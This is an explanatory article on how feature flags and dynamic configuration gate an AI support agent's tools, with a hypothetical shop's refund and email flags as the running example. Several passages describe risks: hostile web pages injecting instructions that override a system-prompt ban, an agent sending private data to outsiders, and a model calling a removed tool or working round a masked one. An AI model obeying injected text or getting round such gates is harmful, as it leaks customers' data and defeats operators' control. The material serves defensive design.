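# Feature flags and dynamic configuration as runtime gates on AI agent capabilities

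## What are feature flags, and what do they control in an AI agent?

A feature flag is a named setting that a program reads while it runs and that selects which behaviour is active. Programmers also call it a feature toggle, switch, bit or flipper. In its simplest form it is an if-statement, the ordinary construct by which a program does one thing when a condition holds and another when it does not:

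```
if flag_is_on("new_checkout", customer):
    show_new_checkout()
else:
    show_old_checkout()
```

A feature flag differs from an ordinary condition in where its value comes from. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, the software consultant Pete Hodgson (2017) starts with a version in which a programmer writes true or false into the code, so changing the value means editing the program. He then replaces the fixed value with a function call, as above, that looks the value up elsewhere, perhaps in a database or in a service that distributes settings to every server. An operator can now change the stored value, and the running program takes the other branch once the new value reaches it. In the last version, the function also receives information about the request, such as who the customer is, so the same program can show the new checkout to one person and the old one to the next.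 Hodgson recommends using off for the existing behaviour and on for the new one, and most of what follows assumes this convention.

Feature flags can hold more than true-or-false values. *Introducing Flagship* (2026) announces a flag service from the network company Cloudflare that also accepts text, numbers and structured documents. Flags like these overlap with dynamic configuration, which is any setting that running software picks up without a new release. Large companies use dynamic configuration for far more than features. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015) describes engineers changing live settings to shift traffic between regions, choose who gets an alert when something breaks, and update machine-learning models. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers of mobile apps at Meta, formerly Facebook, commit changes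 to settings about 15 times as often as changes to code. Still, 69 percent of the settings in the Android version of Meta's largest app are true-or-false values.

### Deploying code without releasing it

*Feature Flags* (Shore and Warden, 2021) separates putting new code on the servers from giving it to users, two steps that many teams combine. Programmers deploy the code, switched off, whenever it suits them, and someone releases the behaviour later by changing a setting.

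*Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) traces the use of if-statements for continuous delivery (keeping software fit for release at any moment) to the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2009. Flickr's programmers all worked on one shared copy of the code and sent it to the live site several times a day. This worked well for small repairs but was awkward for features that took months to build. As they explain in Flickr's *Flipping Out*, they committed unfinished code behind a setting that was false on the public site and true on the development machines, then launched the feature by changing the public setting to true. A second mechanism, the "flipper", worked per user, so a developer could turn on her own half-built feature without running into everyone else's. They limited this to the development team because unfinished code could corrupt data.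 After each launch, they had to delete the old version of the code.

Kitchen Soap's *convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012), a first-hand account of several Flickr launches, gives a sense of how it helps to run a feature hidden from users before launch. A redesigned homepage made roughly ten times as many database calls as the old one. It had already run hidden for ten days before it was turned on for users, and the launch was uneventful. Tagging people in photos could not be properly tested this way because the data it needed did not exist yet.

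In a dark launch, engineers test a feature on the live system while keeping it hidden from users. Facebook was doing this by 2008. Its new chat service had to cope with all 70 million users at once, and Facebook tested it by having live pages generate chat traffic without showing anything on the screen (Willison, 2008). Facebook controls which users see which code with a tool called Gatekeeper. *Development and Deployment at Facebook*, by Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, explains why the company needed it. A new version of the site was a file of about 1.5 gigabytes that took some 20 minutes to reach every server, and hundreds of tests could be under way at the same time, so installing and removing code for each test was impractical. Instead, the deployed program contained all the code, finished or not, and Gatekeeper controlled which parts were active.

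Tang and colleagues describe a typical launch. Gatekeeper first enables the feature for the engineers building it, then for 1, 10 and 100 percent of employees, then for perhaps 5 percent of users in one region, and then for a growing share of users worldwide. If a problem appears during the rollout, engineers at Facebook can switch the gate off without restoring an earlier version or rushing out a fix. A kill switch is a flag that operators keep so that they can turn a behaviour off quickly in an emergency.

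### Four kinds of flag

Hodgson thinks it is a mistake to manage all flags the same way. He sorts them into four kinds, based on how long each flag should last and how often its result changes.

A release toggle hides unfinished code. It should last a week or two, or somewhat longer if a product manager is holding a feature back for a marketing campaign. An experiment toggle divides users into groups and sends each group consistently down one code path, so the team can compare results. Its configuration has to stay the same until the results are statistically significant, which takes hours or weeks depending on traffic. If the experiment runs much longer than that, other changes to the product spoil the comparison.

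Operations toggles let the people who run a system turn something off or down when it malfunctions or strains the servers. Hodgson expects teams to remove most of these toggles once a new feature has proved reliable, but to keep a few almost indefinitely as kill switches. One online retailer he advised used them to turn off non-critical features on its purchase pages just before a popular product went on sale. Permission toggles give a feature to particular people, such as staff or paying customers, and can last for years. They resemble authorization, which checks whether an identity may perform an action on a resource, but TMAP's *Feature toggles*, part of a guide to software testing, warns against confusing the two.

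These lifetimes are rules of thumb, and sources differ on them. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues count operations toggles as long-lived, and list a fifth kind that developers use for testing and debugging. TMAP lists permission toggles as having only a medium lifespan. In practice, A/B tests (comparisons between groups of users) may also be more common than feature rollouts. In Guo and colleagues' figures for Meta's mobile apps, A/B tests account for about 41 percent of settings and feature rollouts for 26 percent.

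### The parts of an agent that a setting can reach

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are software functions, such as a database search or a payment request, that the model can ask for by name. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that makes this work. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as the model plus everything around it that lets it act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together.

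On each turn the harness assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages), the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, then sends it to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Otherwise it delivers the answer and stops. Cloudflare's *Harnesses* also places approval steps in the harness, along with the call to the operator's chosen model provider.

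All of this is ordinary code, and an if-statement can go anywhere in it. An operator can therefore change a good deal of what an agent does while the model stays exactly as its developer trained it. The main settings are these, with examples for an agent that answers a shop's customers:

| Setting | What it determines | Usual form of the value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which language model answers | Text | A cheaper model for questions about opening hours |
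| Reasoning effort | How much work the model does before it answers | A level, such as low or high | High for disputed charges |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Text | The shop's returns policy |
| Tool list | Which tools the harness offers the model | True or false for each tool | Email tool present or absent |
| Permissions | How far each tool reaches | Structured rules | Only the record of the customer in the conversation |
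| Approval rules | Which calls wait for a person | Structured rules | A person confirms every refund |
| Spending limits | How much money or computation the agent may use | Number | A ceiling on each refund |

The last three rows can matter as much as the tool list. In Anthropic's sample test, a support agent has to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation. An agent with the same refund tool but no limit could refund any amount, yet a dashboard that showed only which tools were on would look the same for both agents.

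A capability flag controls whether an agent may use a particular tool or permission. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends these flags in *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, because taking the whole agent offline when one feature misbehaves deprives users of everything that still works. AWS recommends putting the main switch at a tool gateway, a service outside the model that receives every tool call and can refuse it. It also advises operators to decide in advance what the agent will do when a capability is off, such as using cached data when live data is disabled. AWS warns that without a fallback, turning off a capability can make the agent fail instead of continuing with reduced functionality.

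AI companies have adopted existing feature-flag systems largely unchanged. OpenAI used the flag and experiment platform Statsig to ship its products before it agreed to buy the company, a deal it announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* reports that under a May 2026 agreement, the analytics company Amplitude takes over Statsig's brand and customers, while the original team stays at OpenAI. At a smaller firm, Donepudi (2026) recalls in *Feature Flags Just Had Their OpenTelemetry Moment* that he dismissed flags as overhead for a part of the product that nobody yet used. Once real users arrived, he needed to turn off an AI assistant that was scattered across the product and not ready for anyone, and later to turn it on for chosen organisations first.

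### A support agent with five flags

Suppose that the shop puts five of its support agent's capabilities behind separate flags:

- **Read customer records:** look up a customer's orders, address and past complaints.
- **Read web pages:** open pages outside the company, such as a courier's tracking page.
- **Draft replies:** write an answer for a member of staff to check and send.
- **Send email:** send a message to a customer directly.
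- **Issue refunds:** return money through the payment system.

When the first three flags are on, the agent prepares work and a person finishes it. The fourth lets the agent send messages outside the company without a person reviewing them first, and the fifth lets it move money.

Any of these flags can be any of Hodgson's four kinds, and can change kind over time. In his example, a shop's panel of recommended products starts behind a release toggle during development. This becomes an experiment toggle to test whether the panel raises revenue, then an operations toggle to turn the panel off under heavy load. The refund flag could change in the same way. It stays off while programmers connect the payment system. Then the shop turns it on for half of its accounts and compares costs and complaints with the other half. (Products for this stage have begun to appear. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production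 Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes one that compares versions of an agent on live traffic.) Later the shop turns the flag on for everybody and keeps it as a kill switch in case of a wave of fraud. If the shop instead reserves automatic refunds for long-standing customers, the flag is a permission toggle that may be there for years. Hodgson would have different people manage the flag at different stages, even though the if-statement in the code never changes.

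Widening an agent's powers one flag at a time may still be unsafe, even though each step is small, reaches only a few customers at first, and can be reversed by an operator. The checkout flag at the start of this section chose between two pieces of code that programmers had written in advance, whereas the refund flag lets a model pay out money and decide when to pay, how much, and which customers' claims to accept. Powers can also create new risks in combination. Reading web pages exposes the agent to text written by strangers, which matters little while a person checks every draft. But if the agent can also read customer records and send email, a hostile page might induce it to send private data to an outsider, even though none of the three flags would look alarming by itself.

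Cloudflare's Flagship announcement describes a future in which agents write new code behind a flag, enable it for a small group, watch the results and extend the rollout themselves, within boundaries that people have set. The flag limits the effects of the agent's code but does little to limit the agent itself, because the agent operates the flag. According to Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, the company built a separate control, WriteGuard, before giving agents wider power to change its internal systems, because it could not count on every employee to configure every agent perfectly or watch each tool call.

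## How does a flag decide who gets a capability?

Suppose that a customer writes to the shop about a late parcel, and the support agent's harness has to determine whether to offer the model the email tool. The harness sends a query to the flag platform, the service that stores flags and evaluates their rules:

```
email_on = flags.getBooleanValue("send_email", false, {
    targetingKey: "account-2041",
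    staff: false,
    country: "FR"
})
```

The call contains the flag's name, a value to use if the evaluation fails (here `false`), and an evaluation context, a set of attributes describing the subject of the decision. Its form follows OpenFeature, an open standard for flag calls. Cloudflare built its flag service on OpenFeature so that customers could switch providers by editing one line of configuration, and Google Cloud's *Use gradual feature rollouts* relies on the same interface. The targeting key identifies the subject. According to OpenFeature's *Evaluation Context*, the key is optional and can identify a service as well as a person.

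OpenFeature standardises the call but leaves the decision to each provider. The providers mostly work alike, with some differences that matter for agents.

### Rules in order

A targeting rule is a condition on the user, account or session that decides which flag value applies. It may also carry a percentage. The shop's rules for sending email might look like this:

| Order | Condition | Share | Value |
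|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The account has opted out of automated email | Everyone | Off |
| 2 | The account belongs to a member of staff | Everyone | On |
| 3 | Any account | 1 percent | On |
| Default | No rule applied | | Off |

The platform works down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. Account 2041 has not opted out and does not belong to staff, so its result depends on whether it falls within the 1 percent. If it doesn't, the platform reaches the default and returns off. The order matters because, if the opt-out rule were at the bottom, the staff rule would match first and an employee who had opted out would still get automated email.

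In Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts*, an account that meets a rule's conditions but falls outside its rollout percentage continues to the next rule. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* says the first matching rule determines the result, so the flag would be off for such an account and no later rule would be checked. Copying a list of rules from one platform to the other could therefore change which accounts get a capability.

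The staff rule here checks whether the customer's account belongs to an employee, so at this stage the agent can email only the shop's own employees. If the rule instead checked who was logged in at the support desk, any employee's session would pass, and the agent could email whichever customer that employee was helping.

A flag can produce the wrong result even when its list of accounts is correct. In Statsig's *The importance of default values*, an engineer recalls using a flag to decide which companies would receive a stern warning by email. The list of companies to spare was correct, but he had left the percentage at 0, so the flag was off for every company and they all got the warning. If "on" had meant "send the warning", the same mistake would have sent it to nobody.

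### Gatekeeper

Facebook's Gatekeeper uses the same two steps, conditions and then a percentage. Engineers write each condition, called a restraint, in ordinary code, for example to check whether the user is an employee, which country they are in, what device they are using, or how many friends they have. They then combine restraints through configuration. When *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* appeared in 2015, hundreds of restraints made up tens of thousands of gates. Engineers could change a gate's combination of restraints on the live site, but adding a new kind of restraint required new code.

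If a user satisfies the restraints, Gatekeeper samples at the rate the engineer has set. To expand a launch from the feature's own engineers to employees and then to the public, an engineer edits one gate at each stage, changing a restraint or raising the sampling rate. The worldwide stage typically starts with 1 percent of users, then goes to 10 and 100 percent.

Gatekeeper ran billions of these checks per second, using a significant share of the processing power of Facebook's front-end servers, which the company considered worthwhile. It was still in use in 2023, when Adhikari, Bao and colleagues described in *Mobile Configuration at Meta* how servers evaluated the gates and sent the results to phones.

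### From an account to a percentage

A platform could store a table of all users and look up each one's group. As VanHaren (2024), in *Building an experimentation platform*, points out, this would make every flag check a database lookup, which is slow. Statsig calculates the group afresh each time instead:

```
bucket = hash(flag salt + unit identifier) mod 10,000
on if bucket < 10,000 × rollout share
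```

A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The salt is text belonging to the flag or, in Statsig's case, to one rule within it. The unit identifier, such as an account number, identifies whatever the operator wants to divide up. "Mod 10,000" takes the remainder after division by 10,000, which puts every account in a bucket from 0 to 9,999, so the smallest step is 0.01 percent. LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* describes 100,000 buckets, for steps of 0.001 percent.

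Suppose that three of the shop's accounts fall into these buckets for the email flag. None belongs to staff or has opted out.

| Account | Bucket | Staff only | 1 percent (below 100) | 10 percent (below 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2041 | 62 | Off | On | On |
| 2042 | 740 | Off | Off | On |
| 2043 | 4,318 | Off | Off | Off |

The operator raises the share from 1 to 10 percent by editing one number. Account 2041 keeps the capability because its bucket does not depend on the share, and any bucket below 100 is also below 1,000. Raising the share only adds accounts, and lowering it removes the most recent additions first.

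If the shop turns the rollout off after a fault and later returns to 1 percent, the same accounts get the capability again. Statsig guarantees this only if the operator reuses the old rule, because a new rule gets a new salt. If the operator deletes the old rule and writes a new one, the repaired agent will go to a different 1 percent of customers.

A percentage rollout is also only approximate. Each account has a 1 percent chance of landing below 100, so a shop with 200 accounts should expect two in the first stage but has about a 13 percent chance of getting none. Accounts also differ in size, so if one of the two is the shop's largest trade customer, the 1 percent stage could cover a large part of the shop's email.

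### Shared and separate salts

Most platforms give each flag its own salt, so an account can be in the first 10 percent for one flag and well outside it for another. In Unleash's *Stickiness*, for example, the salt is the flag's name unless the operator changes it. Amplitude's *Experiment Evaluation* explains that without separate salts, a user who got the new version in one experiment would get it in every experiment.

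For an agent, the salts also determine how many customers are exposed to a combination of powers. Reading customer records, reading web pages and sending email are more dangerous together than apart. Suppose that the shop has 10,000 accounts and opens each of these capabilities to 10 percent of them:

| | Separate salts | One shared salt |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with at least one capability | About 2,710 | About 1,000 |
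| Accounts with all three | About 10 | About 1,000 |

With separate salts, the dangerous combination is rare at first but soon becomes common as the rollouts grow. At 50 percent each, about 1,250 accounts would have all three. A shared salt puts all the risk on the same thousand customers, but the shop can at least identify them and warn or compensate them. Both arrangements can be useful, but an operator who doesn't think about salts will usually get separate ones.

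Operators can choose the overlap. Unleash lets them set the same salt on several flags. In LaunchDarkly, they define a segment, which is a named group of users, and point each flag at it. Statsig allows only project administrators to copy salts between experiments, and advises them to be careful.

Another approach is to use one flag whose value is a whole set of tools. In LaunchDarkly's product for agents, targeting rules select a complete configuration, including the model and its instructions, and operators can attach or detach tools in each version. The shop could define one version that drafts replies and another that also sends them, but none that combines email with web browsing. Each account would then receive a set the shop had designed, which seems safer than having three independent hashes determine the combination.

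### Choosing the unit for an agent

The formula works with any identifier, but the choice matters more for an agent than for a new checkout page, because a page usually has one visitor, while an agent's work can involve a customer, the customer's business, an employee and several pieces of software. *Why Agent Systems Need Feature Flags, Not Just Permissions*, an article by the flag vendor FeatBit, recommends passing in the user, account, agent identity, workflow, session and tool, among other attributes. Conditions can use all of these, but each percentage rollout needs a single identifier to hash.

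**User.** Deciding by user suits an agent that works for one person. The context in *Feature Flag Integration*, a description of a coding agent's internals, includes the user's ID, email address, platform and session. Deciding by user works less well for the shop, because two employees of the same trade customer could ask about the same order and the agent would email only one of them.

**Account.** Everyone at the same customer gets the same behaviour, and staff can list which customers the agent may email. This probably suits the email and refund flags best, since messages and payments affect the whole account.

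When a flag is assigned by **session**, each new conversation gets a new draw. Spotify's *Flags reference* includes this option. It is harmless for a change of wording but would be a mistake for refunds, because if the flag is on for 10 percent of sessions, a customer who starts ten conversations has about a 65 percent chance of reaching an agent that can issue one.

Hashing on **agent identity** can work for a company that runs hundreds of separately named agents. If one agent serves every customer, there is only one identifier to hash, so the flag is either on or off for all of them. Ferber (2026), in *How Splits Work in Vercel Flags*, gives the same warning about dividing users by subscription plan, because everyone on a plan lands in the same bucket.

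Hashing a task's identifier gives every step and retry in that task the same flag result. Each new task is assigned separately, so over time nearly every customer will encounter the new capability in at least one task.

An operator can use one unit in a flag's conditions and another for its percentage, for example by limiting email to delivery enquiries and then enabling it for 10 percent of accounts.

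### Sub-agents and background jobs

All of this depends on the flag check receiving the account number. When a customer is chatting with the agent, the harness has that number. But the agent may start a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the task, or leave a job to run overnight. The new process may have its own name but not the account number.

OpenFeature can carry context through a request or a thread (one line of execution in a program) so that programmers need not pass it to every check. The specification still marks this feature as experimental, and some programming languages may not support it. A job that starts hours later on another machine is outside the original request, so the harness has to store the account number with the job and restore it when the job starts. Statsig's software also doesn't store a user's attributes between checks.

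If the identifier is missing, the result depends on the platform:

| Platform | Result of a percentage rule without the right identifier |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A new random bucket at each check, if no other identifier is set |
| Unleash | Uses the session ID, or a random number if that is missing too |
| Statsig | Hashes the empty value, so all such jobs share one bucket |
| Spotify | The rule does not match, but an empty string counts as an identifier |
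| Vercel, as described by Ferber | The fallback value chosen by the operator |
| LaunchDarkly, given a device instead of a user, for example | The first listed value with a share above zero, which may be "on" |

Random buckets are a particular problem for agents because agents take many steps. If the harness checks a 10 percent flag on each of 20 turns, it has about an 88 percent chance of offering the email tool at least once. In LaunchDarkly, turning on a flag for half of all users can turn it on for every background job that identifies itself as something other than a user.

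A wrong identifier can be harder to notice than a missing one. OpenFeature lets a program set a global context, which each check combines with more specific details. Suppose the shop's overnight service sets its own name as the global targeting key, and this name hashes to bucket 740. If its jobs omit the customer's account, the platform hashes the service's name without any error. At 1 percent, the overnight agent cannot email anyone. When the operator raises the rollout to 10 percent, the agent can email every customer whose case it handles, while the dashboard still shows a 10 percent rollout.

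The shop can avoid this by copying the customer's account number into every sub-agent and queued job and having the harness withhold the tool when the number is missing. The AI company DataRobot similarly checks individual users, for example to hide a sandbox tool, which runs code in isolation, from people without access. For its gallery of agent tools, DataRobot's code reads the user's credential from the current request and returns false if the check fails.

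## What changes inside an agent when a tool is switched on or off?

The shop can act on a flag by withholding the tool from the model, telling the model not to use it, or rejecting the model's calls to it. These methods differ mainly in what happens if the model attempts a refund anyway.

A tool call begins as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the provider puts each tool's definition (its name, description and parameters) into the system message, in a syntax that the model learned in training. The model can then output a request for, say, `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount, but no money moves until the harness runs it. A capability flag can act at five points along the way:

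| Where the flag acts | What the model receives | If the model attempts a refund anyway |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The tool's definition and an instruction not to use it | The refund goes through |
| Tool list | No definition of the tool | The refund goes through if the harness still has the code for it and doesn't check the flag again |
| Masking | The definition, as before | The model cannot output the call, but may reach the same result with another tool |
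| Harness | The definition, then an error if it calls the tool | The harness refuses, but other software can still issue refunds |
| Tool gateway | The definition, then an error if it calls the tool | The gateway refuses, whichever program sent the call |

An instruction in the system prompt is the weakest way to switch a tool on or off. OpenAI recommends using the system prompt to describe when and when not to use each tool, which works for ordinary guidance, such as offering an exchange before a refund. But if the model misjudges a case, or text on a hostile web page overrides the instruction, the harness still issues the refund.

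If the harness leaves a tool off the list, the model will seldom call it. But the model can still output the tool's name, for instance by copying an earlier call in the same conversation. In OpenAI's sample code, the application matches the name in the model's output to a function and runs that function. If the shop took the refund tool off the list but left its function in place, a copied call could still issue a refund. The harness therefore needs to check the flag when it assembles the list and again just before it runs a call.

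Adding a tool can also change how the model uses the others. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), based on experience building the general-purpose agent Manus, reports that a model with many tools is more likely to pick the wrong one. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

Masking works on the model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a score. Manus leaves all the tool definitions in place and changes the scores so that the model cannot choose certain tools at certain moments. Related tools have names that share a prefix, such as `browser_` or `shell_`, so the harness can write the start of the model's reply itself, up to `browser_`, and the model can then choose only among the browser tools.

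A company that accesses its model through a provider can mask tools only in the ways the provider allows. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting limits calls to a subset of the listed tools, and another setting prevents tool calls altogether. Manus's method of starting the model's reply would not work with every model today. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that supplies the beginning of the reply, and several other recent Claude models no longer let the harness force the use of a tool.

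A harness can refuse a tool call after the model has chosen to make it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents that treats each tool call as a proposal, which the application around the model must authorise before anything happens. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety for this software. Because the harness can read the details of the call at this point, it can allow a refund of 40 euros and refuse one of 400, whereas removing or masking the tool blocks both.

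A tool gateway can make the same check outside the harness, and AWS suggests writing its rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. The gateway also covers sub-agents, overnight jobs and a buggy harness, as long as none of them has another way to reach the payment system. If an overnight job has its own password for that system, turning off refunds at the gateway won't stop the job from issuing them.

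The effect of turning off a tool also depends on how the system refuses its use. Since October 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to turn off Anthropic's web fetch tool, which opens web pages. In Anthropic's managed agent service, the agent then receives an error for each attempted fetch and can carry on with other work. But if a company runs its own harness and still lists the tool in a request to the model, the whole request fails, which would stop the agent entirely.

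Operators can combine these methods. For refunds, the shop should probably rely on the gateway to stop the payment, and also tell the model that refunds are unavailable so that it doesn't keep trying.

### Changing the tool list in mid-conversation

Because the harness resends the whole conversation on every turn, providers keep a prompt cache, a stored copy of what they computed for the beginning of a recent request. If the next request starts with exactly the same text, the provider reuses the stored computation and charges less for that text.

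Tool definitions come near the start of the prompt, so changing one can invalidate the cache for everything after it. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* gives the order as tools, system prompt, then messages. Editing a tool definition invalidates the cache for all three, while changing the setting that controls which tools the model may choose invalidates it only for the messages. OpenAI offers `allowed_tools` so that customers can restrict tools without editing the list and losing the savings from caching.

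The savings are large because agents read far more than they write. Ji reports about 100 tokens of input for each token of output at Manus, and in 2025 uncached input on the Claude model he cites cost ten times as much as cached input. That price ratio has since grown on some models. In October 2026, Anthropic lowered the price of cached input on Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 10 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary price. Storing text in the cache costs 25 percent more than ordinary input, according to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*.

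At those prices, reading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs 1 cent, and processing and storing it again costs 25 cents. If the shop had 1,000 such conversations open when it removed the refund tool, it would pay about $240 extra, and the next reply in each conversation would be slower. This is no reason to delay an emergency stop. The extra cost and delay matter more if a flag keeps changing, because each change would force the provider to process the conversation again. This could happen on a platform that assigns a new random bucket at every check.

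Removing a tool can also confuse the model, because the conversation still contains calls to it. Ji found that this often led to calls in the wrong format or to tools that did not exist, unless the harness constrained the output. He also observed that models tend to repeat patterns in their recent history. If the refund tool disappears after an agent has refunded two of the three broken items in an order, the two successful calls in the history make a third more likely. Ji gives no error rates, and his account comes from one company using 2025 models, so current models may cope better.

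On some newer models, editing the tool list can stop the conversation. Claude models return an encrypted record of their reasoning, which the harness sends back on later turns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on Claude Fable 5.2, the provider rejects the request if the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed since the model produced that reasoning. Anthropic added this check because people were editing conversations to extract the model's reasoning and train rival models on it, but it also affects operators who remove a tool for ordinary reasons. A flag that removes a refund tool could break every open conversation that contains such a record.

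The operator can instead have the provider drop the old reasoning, and the model continues without it. Anthropic advises this only as a stopgap because it can make the model produce much more output. A better option, in testing since July 2026, lets the harness add or remove tools between turns without editing what came before. Since September, the harness has also been able to put a new tool's full definition in a later message.

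Tool search is another way to keep the beginning of the request unchanged. The harness leaves most tool definitions out at first, and the model looks up the ones it needs, which then appear later in the conversation. Anthropic developed it for agents with many tools and gives the example of 58 tools from five services, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts.

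Ji advised against adding or removing tools during a task unless absolutely necessary. Where these newer methods are available, losing the cache is a weaker reason to follow that advice. Changing the tools can still confuse the model, at least until the harness notifies it of the change.

### Tool gates in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seems to use remote flags for individual tools, though the evidence comes from an outside analysis of its code. The analysis, *Feature Flag Integration*, describes an `isEnabled` function on each tool. For ThinkTool, this function returns true only if a setting on the user's machine is on and a remote gate is open. Claude Code stores the results of gate checks, so a later change to a gate would not affect a session already under way. However, the code reproduced in the analysis contains a simplified gate check that always returns true,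 so it shows how Anthropic could turn off a tool remotely but not whether it has done so.

Anthropic's *Environment variables* confirms that Claude Code fetches feature flags and that some features stop working if the user turns this off. The evidence linking the flags to particular tools still comes from the outside analysis.

Claude Code users can also turn tools off themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that when a user denies a whole tool, the model cannot call it from the next request onward. If tool search is active, the definitions sent to the model stay the same and the prompt cache remains valid. Otherwise, Claude Code removes the tool's definition, which invalidates the cache, and lifting the denial invalidates it again. A narrower rule, such as one against deleting files from the command line, leaves the tool visible to the model, and Claude Code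 applies the rule when the model attempts a call.

Tools can also disappear without anyone changing a setting. Claude Code gets some of its tools from separate programs, which can crash or disconnect during a session. A harness that can handle such a loss is already partly prepared for a flag that turns a tool off.

### Planning what the agent does instead

AWS asks operators to document their chosen fallback next to each capability so that whoever operates the switch knows what will happen. They should test the fallback along with the main code and check that its results are acceptable, since a fallback can run without errors and still be useless. AWS also recommends telling users when a feature is unavailable.

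Its examples include replacing semantic search with keyword search, and complex reasoning with simpler rules. In both, the agent does a cruder version of the same job. Refunds have no cruder version, because the shop either pays the customer or doesn't. The natural fallback is a queue, where the agent records the order, amount and reason, and an employee decides.

To test this, the shop could run its agent on past complaints with the refund flag off. It should check that the agent doesn't promise money it cannot send, or offer a discount code in place of the refund. It should also check that the staff can keep up. If the agent normally issues 500 refunds a day, turning off the flag gives them 500 more cases a day, probably when something else has already gone wrong.

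AWS also recommends an alarm for when agents use a fallback more often than normal. An agent may use a fallback because a tool has failed, even though the tool's flag is still on. At the shop, a growing refund queue might be the first sign that the payment system was rejecting requests.

### A refund in progress

Suppose that a customer on account 2041 reports that a 40-euro lamp arrived broken. The agent finds the order, promises a refund, calls the refund tool and then emails a confirmation. Somewhere in this sequence, an operator who suspects fraud turns off "issue refunds". The right response depends on how far the refund has got:

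| When the flag goes off | Has the money moved? | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| After the promise, before the call | No | Tell the model that refunds are unavailable and put the case in the staff queue |
| After the model outputs the call, before the harness runs it | No | Refuse the call and report that no money moved |
| After the harness sends the request to the payment system | Perhaps | Wait for the real result and give it to the model |
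| After the payment, before the confirmation | Yes | Let the agent send the email |

The first case is awkward because the agent has already made a promise. The queue entry should include that promise so the employee knows what the customer expects. In the second case, a harness that checked the flag only when assembling the tool list would still make the payment.

The third case is the most dangerous because switching the flag off cannot cancel a request that the payment system has already received. If the harness reports that refunds are disabled, the agent may tell the customer that she has not been paid, and an employee may then pay her again. If no result arrives, the harness or an employee should look up the refund in the payment system before anyone retries it. Jin and colleagues list cancellation as one safeguard against irreversible actions, but only where the tool supports it.

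Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how an operator can add a notice partway through a conversation without losing the cache. The provider rejects a notice placed between a tool call and its result, so the harness must deliver the refund's result before announcing that further refunds are off. Anthropic also advises stating what has changed, because Claude's training makes it resist orders that seem to work against the user. "Automatic refunds are now unavailable" should work better than "ignore the customer's request for a refund".

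Some payment systems need two calls, one to create a refund and another to release the money. If the flag is switched off between them, refusing the second call leaves the refund pending. The shop would want that during a wave of fraud. If it turned off refunds only because the agent was wording its confirmations badly, it would be better to finish the refunds already under way. Because a true-or-false flag can't distinguish these cases, the shop could use a flag with three text values: "on", "finish those already started" and "off".

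Turning refunds back on may not fully restore the agent's earlier behaviour. Ji recommends leaving failed calls in the conversation because they make the model less likely to try the same action again. This helps while the flag is off, but the refusal and the notice remain in the conversation after the flag is turned back on. The harness should therefore add a new notice that refunds are available. Otherwise the agent may keep sending this customer to the staff queue.

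## How fast does a change arrive, and what if a flag cannot be read?

When an operator turns off refunds, agents can keep issuing them until the change reaches the software that runs their tool calls. The propagation delay is the time between changing a setting and the last running copy of that software acting on it. It depends mainly on how the flag platform delivers changes.

With push delivery, each server keeps a connection open and the platform sends changes over it as they happen. With polling, each server checks for changes at intervals, perhaps once a minute. In both cases, flag checks normally read a local cache of the settings on the server, so they still work when the platform is down. A program may also read its flags once at the start of a session and keep those values until the session ends, as Claude Code seems to do with its tool gates.

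Checking with the platform before every tool call would cut the delay to almost nothing, but each call would take longer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off for signed permission tokens that an agent carries from one service to another. A token that the receiving service can verify entirely by itself is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. Requiring the service to check elsewhere that the token is still valid makes revocation easier but adds a network request to every use.

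### Seconds on servers, hours on phones

Facebook's Configerator, which distributes settings for Gatekeeper and other systems, pushes changes to servers. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* gives its timings as of 2015. Committing a change to the shared repository took about 5 seconds, and a program watching the repository took about 5 more to fetch it. The change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents in about 4.5 seconds. The total was about 14.5 seconds, after a canary test of about 10 minutes.

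The last step is fast because the change spreads through a tree. A few central machines send it to hundreds of intermediate ones, which notify a small program on every server. This program also saves the settings to disk, so applications can keep running on old settings even if all of Configerator fails. Servers receive changes in the same order but at slightly different times, so for a few seconds a sub-agent on one server could still have a tool that the main agent on another had lost.

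Distribution of configuration files slowed as Facebook grew. Some files reached 5 megabytes, and one machine could serve a file that large to only about 2,000 others, so a frequently updated file might take tens of seconds to arrive. A few changes that many servers were watching could also hold up other updates. Facebook therefore built a replacement in which servers pass files to one another, with a target of under 5 seconds for millions of machines. An operator who sends bulky data through the same channel as a kill switch should measure how long the switch takes to arrive when the channel is busy.

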